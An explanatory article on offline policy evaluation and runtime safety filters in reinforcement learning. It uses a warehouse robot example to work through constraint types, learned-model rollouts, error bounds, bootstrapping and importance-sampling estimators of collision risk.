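# Offline policy evaluation as a safety method: how it differs from online constraint enforcement, and where it is reliable

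## Policies, learned dynamics and the two places for a safety check

Before an automated decision-maker is deployed, offline policy evaluation methods estimate how well and how safely it would behave, using records of past behaviour or a simulation built from them. Online constraint enforcement, also called runtime enforcement, takes place while the system is running. A separate component checks each action before the system takes it and replaces any that would break a limit. Both methods have roots in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error.

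Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether a program is safe around people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but a program can learn from the existing treatment histories of earlier patients.

### The vocabulary

The usual mathematical description of such a system is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, which for a robot might be its position and its distance from the nearest person, and it takes an action a. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the action, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. An engineer may have written the rule by hand, or it may be a neural network. The dynamics, written P, describe how the state changes, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads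 to state s′. One run from start to finish is an episode, and H is its length in steps. Each step has a reward r, which measures progress on the task, and a cost c, which measures harm. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also defines the occupancy of a policy, which is how often the policy visits each combination of state and action.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Whether it holds depends partly on what the engineers include in the state. If people move differently just after a fright, the state has to include whether the person was recently frightened.

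With these pieces, the probability of a whole episode is a product, which Levine and colleagues write in essentially this form (d₀ is the probability of the starting state):

d₀(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

Replacing an old policy with a new one changes the π terms but not the P terms, so data recorded under one policy can carry information about another.

In practice, P is usually unknown, so engineers fit a model to data to predict the dynamics. This learned model is called a world model when it generates rich observations such as video. Engineers can run a policy inside the model, which supplies each next state. A simulated episode of this kind is called a rollout.

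### A robot passing a person

The later arguments can be checked against a small example, in which a warehouse robot passes a person in ten steps, going either slow or fast at each step. The reward is the time saved by going fast. A fast step causes a collision with probability 0.002, and a slow step never does. A collision has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the robot finishes its ten steps even after a collision.

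The warehouse has a log of 10,000 episodes from an old policy that goes fast 10% of the time, choosing afresh at each step. Its engineers have three new policies, which go fast 20%, 50% and 100% of the time. The old policy is the behaviour policy, since its behaviour produced the log, and whichever new policy the engineers are assessing is the target policy. (The names vary. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses "logging policy" for the first and notes that some authors call the second the "evaluation policy".)

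| Policy | Fast steps per episode, on average | Expected collisions per 10,000 episodes | Chance of at least one collision in an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 10% fast | 1 | 20 | 0.20% |
| New, 20% fast | 2 | 40 | 0.40% |
| New, 50% fast | 5 | 100 | 1.00% |
| New, 100% fast | 10 | 200 | 1.98% |

The warehouse's operators don't know these true figures. They must base any conclusions about the new policies on a log with roughly 10,000 fast steps and perhaps twenty collisions.

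### Before deployment, or at every step

Offline evaluation helps engineers decide whether to deploy a policy. If they estimate from the log that the always-fast policy would cause about 200 collisions in 10,000 passes, they can reject it without ever running it. The decision applies to the whole policy, so it covers every future episode in which the policy would have run.

Runtime enforcement decides whether to allow a single action. Suppose the robot is at its fourth step, the person is a metre away and the policy proposes "fast". The enforcing component sends "slow" to the motors instead. This doesn't change the policy, and the component checks again at the fifth step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a common arrangement in which a component called a shield sits between the policy and the environment, monitors the state and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe.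 The general term for such a component is a safety filter.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, also distinguishes evaluation, which tests claims about safety, from safety mechanisms, which limit risk by changing what the system learns, decides or does.

Online and offline checks also have very different time limits. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a safety filter on a humanoid robot 400 times a second, and each check took about a third of a millisecond. An offline evaluation can run all night, and it can be followed by other tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Horizon, a platform that decides whether to send a user a notification. Horizon automatically runs a set of estimators on logs from the old policy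 and uses the estimates to select new policies for online testing. A policy that passes gets only a fraction of the live traffic at first.

Offline evaluation is harder than scoring an image classifier on a held-out test set. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a classifier's test images come with correct labels, whereas the true value of a policy normally shows up only when the policy interacts with the world, which the offline setting rules out. Checking how closely a policy's actions match the recorded ones is a weak substitute, because several different actions may be good in the same state, and a small error can carry a robot into situations that are absent from the recordings. Gao and colleagues cite a study of six versions of a robot policy in which closeness to recorded actions had an average correlation of only 0.31 with success on the real robot.

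### Limits on the average and limits on every step

Either check needs a definition of "safe enough", and there are two main kinds. An expected-cost constraint limits the average harm over many episodes. With a budget B, it reads:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀] ≤ B

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. According to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this is one of the most popular formulations, partly because it has the same mathematical structure as the total reward and so fits into existing algorithms. Suppose the warehouse sets B at 0.005 collisions per episode, or 50 in 10,000. The 20% policy passes, with an average of 0.004. The other two fail.

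An every-step constraint has to hold at each moment of each episode:

cₜ ≤ w for every step t

With w = 0, this means the robot must never collide. All three new policies fail, and so does the old one already in use. Only a robot that always goes slow would pass. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many critical real-world limits are of this second kind. Their example is a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface. Dropping even one glass violates this limit, however good the robot's average is over many glasses.

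Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, similarly points out that a policy can stay within an expected budget and still behave unsafely in short bursts. The 20% policy is within budget but still hits somebody about 40 times in 10,000 passes. The formula can't determine whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on what a collision does to the person.

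A middle option is to limit the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. Wachi and colleagues show that this probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so the same limit on the expected number is stricter. The difference hardly matters when accidents are rare. For the always-fast policy, the expected number of collisions is 0.02 and the probability of at least one is 0.0198.

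A component that checks actions in advance can't see whether a given fast step will end in a collision. It has to apply the limit to something it can compute beforehand, such as the predicted risk of the action or the robot's speed near a person. This also opens a way to turn an average budget into a rule for single steps. Tomashevskiy divides the budget that remains by the number of steps that remain, and blocks any action whose cost is above the result. (The full method also tightens the threshold in dense or fast-changing traffic.)

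Suppose the always-fast policy runs under this rule with B = 0.005, and each fast step uses 0.002 of the budget, equal to its risk. At the first step the threshold is 0.005 / 10 = 0.0005, so the robot has to go slow. Slow steps use none of the budget, so the threshold rises as fewer steps remain. By the ninth step it is 0.005 / 2 = 0.0025, and the robot goes fast. That leaves 0.003 for the tenth step, so it goes fast again. The episode ends with two fast steps and an expected 0.004 collisions, which is within the budget.

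### Constraints during training

Designers can also address safety earlier, while the policy is still learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts safe reinforcement learning into three approaches: adjusting the reward to favour safe actions, adding a cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. The first two change what the policy learns.

In a common version, the designer picks a penalty λ and trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. Suppose a fast step saves the robot one second and a collision counts as λ lost seconds. A fast step is then worth 1 − 0.002λ. With λ = 400 this is +0.2, so the best policy always goes fast, which makes it the most dangerous of the three candidates despite the seemingly severe penalty. Above λ = 500, the best policy never goes fast.

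During training, Lagrangian methods raise λ while the average cost is over budget and lower it when the cost is under budget. With the warehouse's budget of 0.005, perfect training would end with a policy that goes fast 25% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues warn that with soft penalties of this kind, the policy may be unsafe while it learns, and getting it to settle on a safe rule may be hard. A training constraint shapes the policy, but it doesn't measure how the finished policy behaves, as offline evaluation does, or stop actions while the robot is running, as online enforcement does.

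A policy trained to respect limits can still break them often, as Muraccioli and colleagues found with a walking policy for the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot. Its training included limits on joint position and torque (the twisting force at a joint), and punished violations by cutting practice episodes short at random. On the real robot, the policy still broke limits 10.04 times a second, and 8.97 of those violations were of torque limits. Some of this came from the move to hardware, since the manufacturer's description of the robot was off by more than 8 kg and the team could only partly correct it. But the same policy also broke torque limits 3.14 times a second in simulation. Adding a safety filter cut the total on the real robot to 0.80 a second in the better of two versions, and all the remaining violations were of joint-speed limits, which the training hadn't covered. These results come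 from one humanoid and one training method, so the violation rates may not carry over to others.

Training constraints are still useful, and Tomashevskiy calls them complementary to runtime enforcement. A policy trained under a constraint proposes fewer unsafe actions, and the filter catches those it still proposes.

### Offline and off-policy

People often confuse "offline" with "off-policy" because the terms overlap. "Offline" means there is no new interaction with the real world. "Off-policy" means the data came from a policy other than the one in question.

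Many off-policy learning algorithms are not offline. They reuse old experience but keep adding to it by running the latest policy, as Levine and colleagues explain. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats offline learning as the extreme case of off-policy learning, in which the dataset is fixed and the policy that generated it may be unknown. Older papers often call this "batch" learning. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids that word because a batch learner may also process one batch and then collect another.

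The same distinction applies to evaluation. Counting the old policy's collisions in its own log is offline but not off-policy, and takes only a simple average. Estimating the always-fast policy's collisions from that log is both offline and off-policy, and much harder. How well the log supports such an estimate depends on its coverage, meaning how many of the target policy's states and actions it contains. Sending the always-fast robot out for a week and counting collisions is neither offline nor off-policy. Rollouts in a learned model also count as offline, since no real robot moves, although Gao and colleagues use "offline" only for work with logs and list simulation separately.

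Wachi and colleagues point out that offline training poses essentially no risk in itself, because the program never interacts with the real environment while it learns. The resulting policy may still be dangerous, however. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a policy becomes an online control system once it starts to collect new data, and from then on it has to meet online safety requirements.

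## Testing a policy inside a learned model, step by step

The most direct form of offline evaluation is to run the target policy in a learned model and count what goes wrong. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the procedure in essentially this form:

1. Engineers fit a model to the logged steps. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state and the cost.
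2. They draw a starting state from the log.
3. The policy picks an action in that state, and the model supplies a cost and a next state. The policy then picks an action in the predicted state, and so on until the episode ends.
4. They add up the costs along the rollout, or record whether a failure occurred.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the results.

Zhang and colleagues used neural networks that output a mean and a variance for every number in the next state, and treated the reward as one more number to predict. They trained on 80% of the data and used the other 20% to choose among candidate models.

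The warehouse robot needs a much simpler model, since its only unknown is the collision rate of a fast step. With about 20 collisions in 10,000 logged fast steps, the fitted rate is 0.002. The always-fast policy takes ten fast steps, so its predicted risk of at least one collision is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2.0%. But the collision count would vary between logs of the same size, with a standard deviation of about √20 ≈ 4.5. This gives a 95% range of roughly 11 to 29 collisions, and a ten-step risk of roughly 1.1% to 2.8%.

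### Sampling error and model error

The average in step 5 has a sampling error, which shrinks as the engineers add rollouts. At 95% confidence, the sampling error in the robot's estimate is about 0.9 percentage points either way with 1,000 rollouts and less than 0.03 percentage points with a million.

However, the extra rollouts add no information about the real warehouse. If the true collision rate is 0.0028, the real risk is about 2.8%, but a million rollouts with the model's rate of 0.002 will still give 2.0%. An engineer who reports only the spread of the rollouts will give a range about thirty times too narrow.

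More logged data would narrow the real range, but the estimate may still be biased. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, describe two sources of bias in the model. If the log has no data on an action in some state, the engineers have to assume what that action would do. The true dynamics may also lie outside the family of models they chose, and then the estimate can settle on a wrong value however large the log grows.

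This second bias could arise in the warehouse if a fast step startles the person, making the next fast step more dangerous. Suppose a fast step has a collision risk of 0.0065 if it follows another fast step, and 0.0015 otherwise. The old policy rarely goes fast twice in a row, so its log still contains about twenty collisions in 10,000 fast steps. A model with a single collision rate matches that total, but it predicts a risk of about 2% for the always-fast policy when the real risk would be 5.8%.

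### The simulation identity

An exact formula relates the model's single-step errors to the error in the final estimate. Let J be the policy's expected total cost in the real world and Ĵ its expected total cost in the model. Let V̂ₜ₊₁(s′) be the cost the model predicts from step t+1 onwards if the policy continues from state s′.

Now imagine a hybrid episode, in which the real world supplies the first k steps and the model supplies the rest. With k = 0 the expected cost is Ĵ, and with k = H it is J. Raising k by one changes only a single step, which the real world now supplies in place of the model. Everything before that step is real in both cases, and everything after it comes from the model in both cases. The change in expected cost is therefore the model's error at that one step, weighted by the predicted future cost of the states it leads to. Adding up the H changes gives the whole gap:

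J − Ĵ = Σₜ E[ c(s, a) − ĉ(s, a) + Σₛ′ ( P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ) · V̂ₜ₊₁(s′) ]

Here ĉ and P̂ are the model's cost and dynamics, and E is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits at step t in the real world. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when an agent may rely on a learned model, proves the same identity for rewards by subtracting the model's recursive equation for value from the real one. The identity is a version of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002.

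The robot example agrees with the formula. Suppose the model puts the probability of a collision at each step at 0.0015 instead of the real 0.002, and an episode scores 1 if there is any collision and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps, the model predicts a risk of 1.49%, while the real risk is 1.98%. At each step, the model underestimates the probability of a collision by 0.0005. A collision raises the predicted chance of failure from nearly 0 to 1, so the weight is just under 1 and each step contributes about 0.00049 to the error. The ten contributions add up to the gap of 0.49 percentage points.

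### From the identity to a bound

Engineers can't compute the identity because they don't know P, but they can bound it if they have a limit on the model's one-step error. The usual measure of that error is total variation, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its probability in the real world. If a step's total-variation error is at most ε, its dynamics error contributes at most ε times the spread between the highest and lowest predicted future cost.

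For safety questions, it helps to treat failure as an absorbing state, meaning one that the system never leaves, and to score the episode once at the end. The predicted future cost then always lies between 0 and 1, and the bound becomes very simple:

| real failure probability − predicted failure probability | ≤ H · ε

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for models that predict how a computer program will run. The bound includes an added term for errors in scoring the final state. This term is zero if the model can recognise failures without mistakes.

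To certify a failure probability to within 0.001 over 100 steps, a team needs a one-step error of at most 0.001 / 100 = 0.00001. This is difficult even for the warehouse robot, where the only unknown is one collision rate of about 0.002. Estimating that rate to within 0.00001 with 95% confidence would take about 77 million fast steps, and the log has only 10,000.

The bound is looser still when harm is scored at every step and summed, as with the time a robot spends too close to a person. An early mistake in the predicted state then affects the score at every later step. For scores of at most 1 per step, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error from the dynamics is ε · H(H − 1)/2. With H = 100 steps and ε = 0.00001, the bound is 0.0495, about fifty times the bound for a single score at the end.

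*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* says earlier studies kept rollouts short, often under ten steps, because of this quadratic growth. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the growth linear and says this is the best one can hope for in general. The two descriptions are compatible because Jiang states the bound relative to the largest possible total, which itself grows with the horizon.

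For large errors or long episodes, H · ε can exceed 1, which is useless as a limit on a probability. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace this to the usual proof, which adds ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the model has misplaced nearly all of it. They track how much the real and predicted distributions overlap, and prove that they still share at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability after t steps. The error in the failure probability is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the simple bound is 1 and the sharper one is 0.63. With ε = 0.00001, the two are practically equal, so the sharper bound doesn't make it easier to certify a small risk.

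### Why the bound is a worst case

Some models are as bad as the bound allows. Lobel and Parr construct one with two states. The real system stays in the good state forever, but in the model it moves to the bad state with probability ε at each step and never returns. The errors all push the prediction in the same direction, and each has the largest possible effect. The robot with the wrong collision rate is close to this case, because the same error recurs at each fast step.

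The errors in the identity can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose the model's predicted risk per fast step is 0.003 for the first five steps, as the robot approaches the person, and 0.001 for the last five, as it moves away, while the true risk is 0.002 throughout. The bound allows an error of one percentage point, but the predicted risk of the always-fast policy is 1.98%, which matches the true risk to two decimal places.

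The cancellation depends on the policy. For another policy, which goes fast only on the approach, the same model predicts a risk of 1.49%, but the real risk is 1.00%. A good estimate for one policy is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate for another.

Errors are also harmless when they don't affect the future cost. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the next state has two parts and only one of them influences the reward. The model always gets the other part wrong, so its total-variation error is 1, the maximum, but it evaluates every policy exactly. A warehouse model that always predicted the wrong colour for the person's jacket could also be harmless, as long as the policy ignored colour.

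Total variation is especially unhelpful for models that predict a single next state rather than a distribution. If the real robot stops at 1.000 m and the model predicts 1.001 m, the total-variation error is again 1, because the two states are different. Such models are common, and engineers usually train them to minimise the distance between the predicted and actual states. But a small distance doesn't imply a small total-variation error, and the theory guarantees modest error growth only when the total-variation error is small. Jiang argues that this mismatch, rather than accumulation itself, may explain why learned models have a bad reputation for compounding errors.

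If the predicted future cost changes smoothly with the state, the model's next states only need to be close to the real ones. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the bound that replaces total variation with a distance between the model's distribution of next states and the real one, multiplied by the steepest rate at which the predicted value can change. They note that the bound needs this smoothness assumption. The assumption is questionable near a collision, where a millimetre's difference can turn a near miss into an injury.

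### How errors compound

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. The model's second prediction therefore starts from a slightly wrong state, and its third from a state that reflects two errors. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the resulting drift for deterministic dynamics. Let ε now be the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state in a single step. Let L be the largest factor by which the real dynamics can stretch the gap between two nearby states in one step. After k steps, the predicted state is at most

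ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

away from the real one. With a one-step error of 1 mm, the value of L makes an enormous difference:

| Effect of the real dynamics on a small gap | Largest drift after 10 steps | Largest drift after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink it by 10% per step (L = 0.9) | 6.5 mm | 10 mm |
| Leave it unchanged (L = 1) | 10 mm | 100 mm |
| Stretch it by 10% per step (L = 1.1) | 16 mm | 138 m |

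In experiments, a learned model's prediction errors depend heavily on the system being modeled. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data and the model's training, using both simulated and real data. They found that the system's dynamics had the strongest effect on the shape and size of long-range errors. *SmallWorlds* (2025) describes a task with a spinning object in which the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

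The bound assumes the one-step error stays below ε in every state the rollouts reach, but drift can carry a rollout into states unlike any in the training data, where the model's errors are larger. Jiang cites work by Talvitie in which models of raw images generated configurations the real system could never produce. The bound also compares two runs with the same list of actions, whereas a policy under evaluation reacts to the predicted state. A policy that keeps steering back to the middle of the aisle will correct some of the drift, but one that speeds up whenever the person seems far away will act on the wrong distance.

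For these reasons, accuracy over one step is a poor guide to accuracy over a hundred. In *SmallWorlds*, the MoSim model had relatively low error over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially over longer ones. *PAN* (2025), which introduces the PAN world model, reports that all the models it compared lost consistency as rollouts grew longer, but at very different rates, and that models with strong single-step results were not always stable. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the problem is worst in visually detailed scenes with a lot of physical contact, and no known remedy eliminates it.

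### Better models of a single step

One remedy is to improve the one-step model. The standard network in Zhang and colleagues' study predicts each number in the next state independently of the others. In the warehouse, it could draw "the person steps left" and "the robot swerves left" separately, even though one causes the other. Their alternative predicts the numbers one at a time, each conditional on those already drawn. They call it autoregressive, a word other authors use for any model that takes its own output at one step as input to the next.

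They tested both kinds of model on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid run. The autoregressive models assigned higher probability to held-out data on every task, and their estimates of policy value had the lowest median error of all the methods compared. But on a task in which a robot arm inserts a ball, the autoregressive models' ranking of the policies was negatively correlated with the true ranking.

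Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a model's score on held-out data predicts how accurately it evaluates policies. They compared 96 models on each of four tasks. The models with the best scores were generally accurate evaluators, but among models with poorer scores, the score was a poor predictor of that accuracy.

Lee and colleagues show one way a good fit can mislead. In their constructed example, each of two options has one outcome that matters and ten that don't. The important outcome has a probability of 0.8 under the first option and 0.3 under the second, while each unimportant outcome has a probability of 0.1 under the first and 0.9 under the second. A crude model that must use a single probability per option mostly fits the unimportant outcomes and gives about 0.16 and 0.85, so choosing by its estimates always picks the worse option. A collision is similarly a tiny part of what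 a warehouse model has to predict.

Training on many systems can help when the log is small. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, trained a model on more than a million episodes from 80 simulated environments and then adapted it to three new ones. When they ran target policies inside the model, its value estimates had a lower average error than those of every other method they tested. Two of the limitations they list matter for safety. The model can only predict values within a fixed range taken from its training data, which makes extreme events hard to represent. It is also harder to calibrate than a small network, so its predicted probabilities may be less trustworthy.

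### Ensembles, bootstrapping and pessimism

Any single model may be wrong, so engineers often train an ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ more where there is less data, so the disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines and logged data from only one of them. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times larger for the machine with no data.

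They also keep the same ensemble member for a whole rollout, whereas many earlier methods pick a new one at each step. In evaluation, this lets engineers see when the members disagree. If one member has a collision rate of 0.001 and another has 0.003, separate rollouts give the always-fast policy risks of about 1% and 3%. Switching at random between the members gives about 2% every time.

Bootstrapping produces a range by resampling the data. In the method of Hanna and colleagues, the engineers draw a new log of the same size by picking episodes at random from the real log, with repeats allowed. They fit a model to the new log and evaluate the target policy in that model. They repeat this many times, sort the estimates and read the range from the sorted list. For the warehouse log, the range would be roughly the same 1.1% to 2.8% as in the calculation above.

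Hanna and colleagues call such intervals "semi-safe" because the stated confidence level is approximate, not guaranteed. The approximation is worst for rare accidents. If the warehouse had logged only 100 fast steps, there would be an 82% chance that none of them caused a collision. In that case, every resampled log would also have no collisions, and the bootstrap interval for the risk would run from 0% to 0%.

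Bootstrapping also doesn't remove a bias that all the fitted models share. In the example with the startled person, every resampled model has a single collision rate, so the range centres on 2% and misses the true 5.8%. An ensemble of such models has the same bias. Hanna and colleagues derived a theoretical limit on a learned model's bias, which could in principle be subtracted from the estimate to make it safe, but they found the limit too loose to use this way.

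Engineers who have a set of plausible models can average over them or take a pessimistic view and use the worst one. This choice can decide whether a policy passes. The robot that goes fast 20% of the time has an expected 0.004 collisions per episode at the fitted rate, which is within the warehouse's budget of 0.005. At the upper end of the 95% range, it has an expected 0.0058 and the policy fails. The pessimistic figure seems the better basis for a decision about injuries, but using it only protects against errors that at least one of the models represents.

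### Short and long rollouts

Another way to limit compounding is to stop each rollout after a few steps and use a separate estimate of the remaining cost. Zhu and colleagues show that the error in this estimate adds directly to the model's error, and that the total is a valid bound only if the estimate's error is also limited. A ten-step rollout can't reveal a collision at step 60 unless the estimate accounts for it.

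Engineers can also cover the same time with fewer predictions. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) uses a model that takes a block of several actions and predicts the state at the end of the block. With blocks of ten, a 100-step episode needs only ten predictions in sequence. The diffusion model in *Reinforcement Learning* generates a whole sequence of steps at once, so it has no intermediate outputs to feed back. But fewer predictions don't guarantee a stable rollout. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for world models, warns that the number of predictions a system is set up to make doesn't measure how long it stays accurate.

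Recent work has made much longer rollouts useful, at least for training policies. Ni and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots with rollouts that often ran for 64 to 512 steps, and sometimes for the full 1,000. They stop a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the real data. They also use layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside each network. In the example they plot, predicted states grew out of control after about ten steps without it, but stayed within bounds with it. On one group of 12 datasets, policies trained with larger ensembles also scored higher, averaging 65.9 with five models, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100.

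Long rollouts helped because they reduced the reliance on a learned estimate of future reward, which tended to be far too optimistic. When the team shortened rollouts with a stricter stopping rule, performance on 16 datasets fell to nearly zero. The method did less well on mazes navigated by a simulated four-legged robot, averaging 28.8 compared with 64.9 for the best competing method that uses a learned model. The team attributes this partly to the narrow data and the robot's frequent contact with the ground and walls.

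These results don't carry over directly to safety evaluation. A policy can learn from a rollout that is only roughly right, but a risk estimate of 0.1% leaves very little room for error. The stopping rule also removes the situations where the model is most uncertain, and accidents may be concentrated there. If 1% of rollouts end in a collision and another 2% stop early, the model's estimate of the collision rate over full episodes is between 1% and 3%. A cautious evaluator would count the stopped rollouts as failures.

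World models that predict visual scenes show similar results. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer imagined rollouts produced better robot policies within the range it tested. However, the predictions of the study's comparison model began to deviate substantially after 50 steps on several tasks, and by step 100 they were severely corrupted in all three examples from one set of long tasks. Predictions degraded less with the study's own training method, but this comparison used only one example from each of six tasks.

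*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that most benchmarks report success at one fixed horizon and don't show how accuracy declines as the horizon grows. Engineers can measure that decline with held-out episodes from the log. They feed the recorded actions to the model and compare its predicted states with the recorded ones after 10, 50 and 100 steps. This test covers only situations the old policy encountered, but it can show that a model is unreliable even in those.

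## Estimating risk from logs without a model, and safety tests with a stated confidence

Engineers can also estimate a policy's risk from the log without modelling the dynamics. The standard method is importance sampling, which reweights the logged episodes so that on average they represent the new policy. If the new policy would produce an episode twice as often as the old one, that episode counts double.

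### Importance sampling

An episode's importance weight is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Both probabilities contain the same dynamics terms, so those cancel and only the action probabilities remain. With π for the target policy and β for the behaviour policy, the weight is

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] · [π(a₂ | s₂) / β(a₂ | s₂)] · … · [π(a_H | s_H) / β(a_H | s_H)]

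If C is the total cost of an episode, the estimate is the weighted average over the n episodes in the log:

estimated cost = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ) / n

For the robot that goes fast 20% of the time, each fast step multiplies the weight by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and each slow step multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89. A logged episode with three fast steps gets a weight of 3.5, and one with none gets 0.31.

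The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many logs, if the engineers know the action probabilities and the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. But it is noisy when the weights are very unequal. As a rule of thumb, n logged episodes are as informative as n/m episodes run under the new policy, where m is the mean squared weight. For the 20% policy, the mean squared ratio per step is 0.2² / 0.1 + 0.8² / 0.9 ≈ 1.111, which compounds to a mean squared weight of about 2.87 over ten steps.

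| New policy | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 logged episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% fast | 2.87 | About 3,500 episodes |
| 50% fast | About 27,000 | Less than one episode |
| 100% fast | 10,000,000,000 | A millionth of an episode |

The log contains plenty of fast steps, but only about 16 of its 10,000 episodes have five or more, whereas 62% of episodes under the 50% policy would. Those few logged episodes get enormous weights, which causes the collapse at 50%. For the always-fast policy, only an episode with ten fast steps has any weight, and the chance that the log contains one is about one in a million. The estimate will almost certainly be zero collisions, which an engineer could mistake for perfect safety.

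Long episodes make this worse even when the two policies are similar. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests estimators on a simulated programme of family visits, with horizons from 4 to 64 steps. There, the mean squared ratio for one step is between 1.06 and 1.64, depending on the state. If it were 1.2 at every step, the mean squared weight would be about 18 after 16 steps and 117,000 after 64.

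The learned model in the previous section could estimate the always-fast policy's risk from the same log because it reuses single steps, so every logged fast step is evidence, whatever else happened in that episode. This relies on the Markov assumption, which fails in the example of the startled person. There, the 50% policy would cause 0.019 collisions per episode, but a model with a single collision rate predicts just under 0.010. Importance sampling is still correct on average in that example because its weights depend only on the action probabilities. With this log, though, its typical error would be many times larger than 0.019.

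Jiang and Li (2016) argue in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that every assumption makes an evaluation less credible, and that the bias of a fitted model is generally hard to measure from the data. They acknowledge that fitted models often do better in practice when the state description is exact and the data contain each state and action often enough.

### Ways to reduce the noise

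A collision at step 3 can't depend on what the robot does at step 8, so step-wise importance sampling weights each cost only by the ratios up to the step where it occurs. For the 50% policy, this cuts the variance by a factor of more than six, but the standard error is still about 0.09, nine times the true expected cost of 0.010.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. As Jiang and Li explain, this lowers the variance but introduces some bias, which disappears as the log grows. The method doesn't help with the always-fast policy, where the sum of the weights is almost certainly zero.

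A larger change is to weight states and actions instead of episodes. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) describes this approach as a response to the "curse of horizon", the exponential growth in variance. The weight becomes the ratio of the two policies' occupancies. The 50% policy takes five fast steps per episode where the old policy took one, so each logged collision counts five times. Twenty collisions then give an estimate of 5 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.010 per episode, with a standard error of about 0.002. This estimate exactly matches the learned model's and relies on the same Markov assumption. In larger problems the occupancy ratio is unknown, and engineers have to estimate it.

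Agreement between several estimators can mislead people when the estimators are mathematically equivalent. In the simplest setup in *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for automated debt collection, evaluators use tables of counts and estimate the old policy's action probabilities from the log. A reward model, importance sampling and weighted importance sampling are then algebraically identical as long as the data cover the target policy, so their agreement adds no evidence.

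### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation learns the target policy's future cost directly. Its inputs are logged steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a cost and the next state, together with the target policy. It doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities. Its output is a function Q̂(s, a), the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. Engineers start with Q̂ = 0 everywhere, then repeat two operations:

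1. For each logged step, they compute the target value c + Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Q̂(s′, a′), which is the recorded cost plus the current estimate of what follows.
2. They fit a new Q̂ to these target values by regression, often with a neural network.

After the first round on the robot's log, Q̂ is 0.002 for a fast step and 0 for a slow one, so the estimate for the 50% policy is 0.001 collisions in one step. The second round adds this 0.001 to both actions' estimates, giving 0.003 for fast and 0.001 for slow. After ten rounds, averaging Q̂ over the policy's first action gives 0.010 collisions per episode, which matches the true figure.

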